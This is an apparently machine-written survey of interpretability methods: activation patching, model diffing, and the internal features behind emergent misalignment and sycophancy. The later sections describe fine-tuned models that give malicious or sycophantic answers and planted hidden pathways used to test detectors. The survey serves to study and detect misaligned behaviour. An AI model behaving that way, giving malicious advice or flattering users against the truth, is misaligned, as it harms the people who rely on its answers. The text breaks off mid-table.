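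*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle, which need not correspond to a variable that the model uses. A strong push may put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. To show that movement along a direction helped cause a change in behaviour after a long conversation, a researcher would have to take the hidden states at the end of that conversation and set their projection onto the direction back to its earlier value. If this restored the earlier behaviour, and random pushes of the same size did not, the direction would be a plausible part of the cause.

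## Swapping activations between runs to test a cause

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, so the model's own states set the size and direction of the change. Steering instead adds a vector that a researcher has built, and it may fail only because the vector was the wrong size.

### One patch, step by step

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and a number that summarises the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request but complies when the prompt contains one extra sentence. The number could be the logit of a refusal's first token minus the logit of a compliant reply's first token. Suppose this difference is 4 without the extra sentence and −2 with it.

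The researcher runs both prompts, stores the activations and chooses a site, such as the hidden state at one layer and token or the output of one attention head. In a third run, the model reads the prompt with the extra sentence, but the software replaces the activation at that site with the one stored from the other prompt. All later layers compute as usual. If the gap is now 1, the patch has restored half of the difference:

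$$\frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{with}}}{Y_{\text{without}} - Y_{\text{with}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5.$$

That is enough here to make refusal more likely than compliance. Restoring 30% would leave the logit gap at −0.2 and the greedy answer unchanged, so measuring the gap can reveal partial effects that don't change the answer. Researchers usually repeat the procedure across layers, token positions and many pairs of prompts.

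Because the final token's last-layer state fully determines the next prediction, only smaller or earlier sites are informative.

### Restoring a behaviour and removing it

The patch in the example tests sufficiency. It returned one activation in the changed run to its earlier value, left everything else as it was, and brought back half of the difference. To test necessity, the researcher patches in the other direction, running the prompt without the extra sentence and inserting the activation from the run with that sentence. If the gap falls only from 4 to 3.4, the patch has removed 10% of the difference, so the refusal hardly depends on that site alone. Papers often call the first test denoising and the second noising.

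The tests can disagree when two sites work together.

| How two sites produce the refusal | Restoring one site | Removing one site |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Refusal returns | Nothing changes |
| Both are needed | Nothing changes | Refusal disappears |
| Their equal effects add up | Half the difference returns | Half the difference disappears |

As the second row shows, a restoring patch may leave the output unchanged even when the patched site carries exactly the right information, because that site may have no effect until another site changes too. *PatchLens* is therefore wrong to infer from an unchanged output that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere.

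Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the gap between the two tests. Let $a$ be the original prompt, $a'$ the changed one and $M$ the patched component. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}_{\text{effect of removing}} = \underbrace{Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')}_{\text{effect of restoring}} + \mathrm{INT},$$

where $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the original prompt with $M$ taken from the changed one. INT is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. In the refusal example, removing has an effect of 0.6 and restoring has an effect of 3, so the interaction is −2.4. A negative value means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its original state, perhaps because something else does the same job.

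The interaction is provably no larger than the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are closely matched. A fresh conversation and one with fifty earlier turns differ far more, so running only one of the tests is risky in studies of long conversations.

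### Backup components and self-repair

Much of the evidence about redundancy comes from one task in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these, the name movers, raise the logit of the correct name. Others are backups, some of which take over when researchers disable the name movers. This compensation, called self-repair, can hide a real cause, because removing a component that normally helps produce the answer barely changes the output.

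Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 pairs of prompts for this task. The changed prompts used three different names, so no name appeared twice. Restoring the strongest name mover raised the gap between the two names' logits by 2.58, but removing it lowered the gap by only 0.29. It ranked first among all heads in the restoring test and twelfth in the removing test. Removing the heads that detect the repeated name affected the gap, but restoring them alone did almost nothing, because their contribution depends on other heads that were still in their changed state.

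Patching groups of heads revealed some of the compensation. The effect of removing one backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were also removed. Another backup head lowered the correct name's lead in the intact model but raised it when the name movers were missing. However, three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. A negative interaction with the rest of the model therefore doesn't show which component a head backs up, or whether it is a backup.

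Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit gap between the correct and wrong names by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads in the circuit. The other heads increase the gap when the circuit is intact but reduce it when the circuit is patched. Adding up the effects of single patches can therefore poorly predict the effect of a joint patch.

Choosing more similar prompts reduces these problems but can hide relevant heads. When the changed prompt only swapped the two names, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the prompts with three names. With swapped names, though, the removing test no longer placed any of the four "induction" heads, which help to detect the repetition, among the top 26. It missed them because their effects consist almost entirely of interactions, which this comparison suppresses.

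### What single patches cannot distinguish

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that some interactions leave no trace at all when researchers patch one site at a time. Suppose site A feeds site B, and one number summarises the output of each. B normally equals $2a$, and $a$ is 1 in the original run. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes to $2a$. When the researcher patches B, A stays at 1. The term

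$$(a-1)(b-2a)$$

is zero in both cases, so a theory of the model that contains this term and one that omits it fit every single-site patch equally well. They disagree only if both sites change independently. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, for example, the term is −4.

Single-site patches leave more coefficients undetermined as the number of sites grows. A general cubic formula for two sites has 10 coefficients, and single-site patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. For five sites, the formula has 56 coefficients and the patches can determine only 16 combinations. These counts assume exactly linear links between sites. In 185 recorded cases from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patches always had some sensitivity to cubic interactions, but in 171 cases the interaction that the link predicts showed up over ten times more strongly, in mean square, when both sites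 changed.

Kadu and colleagues then tested whether the effect of a name mover in GPT-2 depends on a head that feeds it. When they held the name mover's output fixed and changed the earlier head, the name mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. These results are compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, because that study compared runs in which the whole prompt had changed, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one earlier head. Kadu and colleagues call their result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

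### Turning one prompt's states into another's

A patch can use a computed activation instead of a stored one. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested whether a simple formula could convert the hidden states from one instruction into those from another. For example, they gave models a set of short stories with the question "What topic is this text about?" and again with "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token. For each layer, they fitted formulas to convert the topic states into the emotion states, with each formula shared across all the stories, and tested them on new stories.

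| Map | What it adds to the map before it |
|---|---|
| Translation | Adds one vector to every state |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Turns or reflects the whole set of states and changes its size |
| Axis-wise scaling | Stretches some directions more than others |
| Affine | Mixes the dimensions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | Uses a small neural network |

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets, translation, which adds the same vector to every hidden state as ordinary steering does, explained the largest share of the change in hidden states. But translation leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so it can't group stories by emotion. Rotation with uniform scaling can't either. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the arrangement of stories found under the emotion question, and the nonlinear map was only slightly better.

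Cheng and Kriegeskorte then ran each model with the first question, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model write up to 50 tokens. Translation alone changed many replies in the intended direction. Each richer map brought the replies' relevance and accuracy closer to their levels when the model was given the second question.

The same affine map worked on new stories, which suggests that changing the instruction affects different stories in much the same way. The map's success also suggests that the model represented a story's emotion even when asked about its topic, since the map received only the states from the topic question. The accuracy of the replies is weaker evidence for this, because layers after the patch could still get the emotion from the story's tokens.

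This tests whether converting one set of states into another with a map is sufficient to change the behaviour. The map can succeed even if the model never performs that conversion itself. The patches also changed only one layer and one token, and the prompts were short instructions, so the result may not extend to changes that build up over a long conversation.

### Swapping states between two framings of a question

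In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states between two framings of the same multiple-choice question. One asked the model to pick the correct options and the other to pick the wrong ones. Both have the same answer key, but models often answer them inconsistently. The researchers ended each prompt with a new token that had no learned meaning, and padded the instructions so that the token was always at the same position. They then replaced its hidden states with those from the other framing, at layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B.

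The swap made some wrong answers right and a smaller number of right answers wrong. The table gives accuracy before and after it.

| Model and test | "Pick the correct options" | "Pick the wrong options" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge and reasoning | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese medical questions | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, general knowledge and reasoning | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
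| GLM-4-9B, Chinese medical questions | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

These states affect the answers. In all eight comparisons, accuracy after the swap was higher than the original accuracy under either framing. The swap therefore doesn't seem simply to transfer one framing's behaviour to the other, which should have moved accuracy under each framing to the other's level.

Alternatively, the model may benefit from combining two readings of the same question. On the medical questions, taking a vote over Qwen's answers to the two ordinary framings gave 80.2%, about the same as the better swapped version alone. Combining the two swapped versions raised this to 81.6%, so the swap may add something beyond a vote. The scoring could also have contributed, because each figure in the table counts a question as correct only if two wordings of the instruction both lead to the right answer. A swap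 that only made the answers under the two wordings agree more often could therefore raise accuracy.

Several controls help narrow down the effect. Adding the new token without a swap hardly changed accuracy, and swapping the last ordinary token's states left most replies nearly unchanged. Random replacements altered the replies much more than the swap did. But when Gao and colleagues moved the new token to earlier positions and then swapped its states, over 95% of the replies were incoherent or invalid, which shows that a patch can easily disrupt a model instead of revealing how it works.

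### Patched states that no input produces

Even if both original states are natural, a mixture of them may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. A patch takes the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$. The result is $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

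$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

about 41% beyond the edge of the disc. They extend the proof to almost any shape of natural region. Only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem, because there every combination of permitted coordinates is itself permitted.

They also found states outside the natural distribution with three common methods: adding an average difference between classes, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and patching learned directions. Such divergence can be harmless, for example when the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part of the vector to zero, so the rest of the model computes what it would have without that part.

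The harmful cases involve pathways that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A when the units' total is positive. Natural class-A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third, and natural class-B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class-B states makes the network classify both as A, as intended, but one of them is classified as A only because the third unit activates. The test therefore appears to show how the network recognises class A, although the network doesn't recognise any natural input that way.

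A patch may also have an effect that appears only in another context. In an extended version of the network, a context value above 0.75 moves the patched state into a third class, whereas natural inputs need a value above 1.25. Testing the patch only with low context values would miss this difference.

### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

Researchers often patch a single direction $v$ instead of a whole activation. If $v$ has length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

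$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can produce the right output by activating a dormant pathway. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, then adds twice the second to the third, so the output is always $x$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

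If we now run the network on 1 and replace its component along the direction halfway between the first two axes with the component from a run on 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input were 5, even though the third value, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The output changed because the patch used the difference between the runs in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value.

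Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the desired answers. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such cases to be common, because many directions in an MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output. They consider patches to the residual stream less vulnerable, and further experiments confirmed a direction they found there.

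Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are ordinary when a representation is spread over several units, and that the test for an illusion can reject valid directions. The test compares patching along the whole direction with patching along only the part that the next weight matrix can read. In the toy network, patching the third value gives the correct output of 5, but patching only the readable part gives 1.8, so the test would count even the direction that the network really uses as illusory.

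The calculation shows a fault in the test, but the two directions aren't equivalent. Only the genuine one follows a value that varies with the input and reaches the output in ordinary runs. Yet the same procedure gives 2.6 for the dormant pathway, so the test ranks the false direction above the genuine one. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescaled the readable part to length 1, which they expected to make the test even harsher. In this network, however, rescaling gives 5 for both directions, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

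Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. In the MLP layers, patches along the learned directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the unpatched examples. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the change in the gap between logits, which can be large without reversing the answer. So both groups accept that these directions exist but disagree about whether they are misleading and how often they matter.

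The dispute is partly about what counts as a representation. A network could contain two copies of the same information whose effects cancel out in ordinary runs, and a patch might alter only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a model would contain such pairs as part of its real mechanism. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such a pair as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

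### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the mechanism the model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so ordinary behaviour stayed the same, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off. If the intended answer disappeared, the patch had depended on a planted pathway instead of the model's normal mechanism.

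Liu and Chen scored several detectors on how well they identified these false successes. One measured the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state. Their own method limits each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards nearby combinations from natural runs. The table gives the range of scores across models and two tasks, choosing pronouns and making verbs agree with their subjects. Guessing would score 0.5.

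| Detector | Pathway pushes single neurons outside their natural range | Pathway uses only unnatural combinations of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each later neuron's range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Natural combinations, then range limits | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched site was often worse than guessing, because false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that small, typical-looking changes can trigger a planted pathway, while genuine success often takes a larger change. The high scores in the first column partly reflect the design, because the planted pathways produce the kind of activity that the new detector limits. The second column is the harder test, and no detector was reliable there in every model.

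Directions found by optimisation were especially prone to false success. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. When they prevented DAS from using the main natural directions, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

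The same detector found little sign of this problem in unmodified models. In any model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range, and none of those that copied the whole state did. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from its usual direction and from one to four of the main natural directions, about 30% of DAS's successes were suspicious.

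These findings support Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is, but only for pathways the detector can catch. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of false successes involving neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of those involving unnatural combinations. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

### Keeping patches close to natural states

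Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training a direction for patching. The penalty grows with the patched state's distance from the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In simulated data, directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and the poor scores of distance-based detectors in Liu and Chen's tests support this warning.

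Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. On GPT-2's pronoun task with the more visible planted pathways, this cut the share of DAS successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well when they barred DAS from the natural directions. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its successes still came through the planted pathways.

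A patch that works through an unnatural pathway may be acceptable if a researcher claims only that the patch can control a model's behaviour. But if the claim is that a long conversation changed the behaviour through a particular activation, the patch has to work through computation that also occurs in the original runs.

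## Comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning

Activation patching between prompts keeps the weights fixed. To see how training changed a model's internal states, a researcher instead keeps the text fixed, runs it through the old and new versions, and subtracts. At layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the activation difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,t} = h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}.$$

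If the tokens and numerical settings are identical, $\delta$ can come only from the change in the weights. Averaging $\delta$ over many texts keeps the part of the shift that the texts share. If one text's state moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and another's from (0, 3) to (1, 2), the values of $\delta$ are (1, 0) and (1, −1), and their average is (1, −0.5).

### When the two sets of coordinates match

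The subtraction makes sense only if each dimension plays the same role in both versions. That isn't guaranteed, because networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden states. For example, if training swapped two dimensions along with the weights that read them, $\delta$ would be large even though behaviour stayed the same.

Hidden-state dimensions usually remain comparable after a short fine-tune because it starts from the old weights and changes them only slightly. The dimensions of two separately trained models may not correspond, even if the models share an architecture. The tokeniser and chat template must also match, or the researcher would be subtracting states for different tokens.

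One way to compare models whose coordinates don't match is a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a few active features, each with its own direction. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a standard way to tell whether feature $i$ is shared, using the lengths of its two directions:

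$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the old model has it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B with this method, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also tests a sparse autoencoder trained on $\delta$ itself, which does require the two models' coordinates to match.

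### Training topics that show up in unrelated text

Even when the coordinates match, the largest difference may reflect the topic of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

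They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged $\delta$ across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words with Patchscopes, and added them to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated requests.

The averages revealed the training topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". When the same model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method. For the cat-loving model, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers.

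To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. GPT-5 could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions.

| Information available | Found the broad aim | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
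| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Differences in hidden states show the topic of the fine-tuning data more readily than the change in behaviour. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". These words don't explain why such a model also gives harmful answers about other subjects. From the differences alone, GPT-5 noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models.

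A better comparison uses a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) does this so that shifts due to the domain cancel out. But harmful and harmless answers may still differ in tone or length. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and warns that this direction may also encode the answers' content or style.

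### What the traces do, and how mixed data removes them

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the traces affect predictions. In three small models, they replaced the fine-tuned hidden state's component along the average difference with that of the original model. This raised loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three, so the shift helped the models predict those documents. The same replacement lowered loss on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models. Minder and colleagues interpret the shift as overfitting, because when every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time.

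As a control, Minder and colleagues replaced components along the difference between two ordinary hidden states, which usually had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, however, the control replacements also did some damage. The researchers think the two versions' representations had moved so far apart that replacing almost any component was disruptive. The control can therefore also be used to check whether the two versions' coordinates still match.

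Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents about a false fact substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in ordinary text also reduced the model's acceptance of the false facts. Acceptance fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, which suggests that most of the trace wasn't needed for the behaviour.

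Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Researchers often test their methods on narrowly fine-tuned models, and Minder and colleagues warn that success on these models may not carry over to broader training.

### Does training build new structure or reuse the old?

A change in behaviour could come from new internal structure or from a different use of existing structure. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations for two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition.

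For each behaviour, a trained classifier picks out a small set of MLP neurons whose activity predicts that behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, it chose 26 of about 459,000 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. The main directions in which these neurons' activity varies span a space called the "behavioural chart". If $U$ contains the directions and $\phi$ is the neurons' standardised activity, the position in the chart is $z = U^\top\phi$. A linear probe on $z$, with weights $\beta$ and offset $\tau$, gives the approximate probability of the behaviour.

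Training "rewrites" the structure if it changes $U$. It "reweights" the structure if $U$ stays the same but the model visits different positions $z$, or if the readout values $\beta$ and $\tau$ change. Amplifying activity within the chart raised repetition in all 23 models tested, so the charts contain something that affects behaviour.

To compare two charts with $r$ directions each, the study computes their overlap:

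$$S = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_{\text{old}}^\top U_{\text{new}}\rVert_F^2.$$

Identical charts score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5.

The main experiment trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. In the table, overlap is the average over four runs. Each of the other columns gives two measurements of the behaviour, separated by a slash, the first after training for more of it and the second after training for less.

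| Training | Overlap with base chart | Repetition | Preference for sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.745 | 0.72 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.939 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.654 | 0.94 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.30 |

The study concludes that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a behaviour's structure, while "reward optimization" mostly reweights it. But the only reward optimisation it tested was DPO, and DPO alone barely changed the behaviour. The model trained to repeat itself more repeated itself slightly less than the one trained to repeat itself less. In the repetition experiments, DPO also used a learning rate 20 times lower than supervised fine-tuning did. A hidden-state chart that barely changes when the behaviour barely changes is little evidence of how DPO works. A fairer test would compare runs that changed the behaviour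 equally.

The overlap may also mostly reflect which neurons the classifier selected. For repetition, DPO gave overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92, with average angles of 3.6° and 7.2°. Swapping one or two neurons would produce these values if one or two of the 25 directions became perpendicular to the old chart and the rest stayed the same. A classifier can swap neurons with similar activity even if the underlying mechanism is unchanged.

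The study also found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the base model's chart still separated examples with the behaviour from those without it 81% to 97% as well as the fine-tuned model's chart did. This further weakens the case for rewriting.

The study's token-level trajectories give a more direct view. The researchers took four prompts, each with a truthful and a sycophantic answer, and ran the same text through the base model and three copies trained towards sycophancy. They plotted every path in the base model's chart:

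$$z_t = U_{\text{old}}^\top\,\frac{\phi_t-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ are the base model's averages and standard deviations. The DPO model's paths stayed mostly within the region that the base model's states occupied. The fine-tuned model's paths moved to a different region for all four prompts, and later DPO did not bring them back.

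In the fine-tuned model, preference for the sycophantic answer could rise even as the hidden-state path moved away from the base model's sycophantic region. Someone tracking only the base model's sycophancy direction could have concluded that the model was becoming less sycophantic. This example covers only four prompts plotted in two dimensions, but it illustrates why a direction needs retesting after training. Fine-tuning may not have built a new mechanism, since the same one could have moved to different coordinates.

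### Features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many topics that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the topic of the data can't explain the change by itself.

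Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an internal cause in GPT-4o's activations, which they could access at OpenAI. They ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much each feature's activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making too many answers incoherent.

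The strongest feature is called the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The ten features were chosen for their steering effects, so it isn't surprising that steering with them worked. The toxic persona feature was also among the 100 whose activity rose most on the fine-tuning data alone, which is more informative because that ranking didn't use any misalignment test.

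The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may therefore give early warning, but its activity can increase without any visible change in behaviour.

No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

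### Removing a direction during and after training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, started from the original model instead. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in hidden states reflected the description of the speaker rather than the answers' wording. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four domains, including medicine and code. The directions from different domains had an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style.

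Nadaf then removed or added these directions and had another language model judge the answers. The random controls used the same number of directions, or a vector of the same length.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no removal | 27.7% of answers misaligned | |
| Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | Random directions: 27.5% |
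| Removing them only after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappears | Random directions: no reduction |
| Adding them to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | Random vector: no misalignment |

The third row matters most for explaining an already misaligned model. Removing the directions eliminated only about a third of its bad behaviour, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. The rest may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been too weak. Nadaf's experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

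With the directions removed, the model's score for giving the bad advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to 0. The 0.0% result may therefore have occurred because the model never learned the bad behaviour, not just because the behaviour didn't spread to other subjects. Nadaf acknowledges this, and also that the random directions may have carried much less of the model's activity.

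Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the training compensating for the steering.

Nadaf also found that fine-tuning on bad data from four domains raised the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128 nats, while fine-tuning on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115 nats. Yet the judge rated 26.9% of the first model's own answers as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's. A fall in the surprisal of misaligned answers therefore isn't good evidence of misalignment unless it is compared with the fall after harmless fine-tuning.

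### Whether different datasets lead to the same direction

Nadaf compared models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After subtracting the shift the models had in common, Nadaf found that the remaining changes still had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random controls. Other studies have had conflicting results. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found low cosine similarity between misalignment directions from different domains at every layer.

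A low cosine between two directions doesn't rule out a shared cause. The directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have the same first component, which could represent misalignment, but their cosine is only 0.2 because their other components, which could represent topic, differ.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) removed a misalignment direction from the hidden states of a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment fell when the direction came from that copy itself, but rose when it came from a copy trained on insecure code.

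The format of the training data may explain part of the disagreement. Nadaf's three models all learned from written advice, while the Olmo experiment transferred a direction from code to advice. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code behaved least like the others.

Fine-tuned models may also differ in how they misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often had very different mixtures of the eight kinds. Removing a direction could therefore lower the overall rate by suppressing one kind of bad behaviour while leaving another unchanged.

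## Designing a study that connects the measures to a cause

Recording every layer of a model produces so many values that some will match a behaviour by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists showed this risk by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

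*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. It averages the hidden states for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then checks whether any layer's principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) correlate with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at $p < 0.05$. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the untrained network had learned nothing about sentiment.

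The correlations come from many tests, each with a significance threshold of 0.05. Even if no real relation exists, about 5% of tests will pass, so checking ten components in each of 32 layers would produce about 16 false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 320 tests, that would be about 0.00016. According to the paper, such a correction was omitted on purpose, and the correlations are not expected to survive one.

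The probe can succeed on random layers because they still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" predict a negative review. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as "fragility".

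| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
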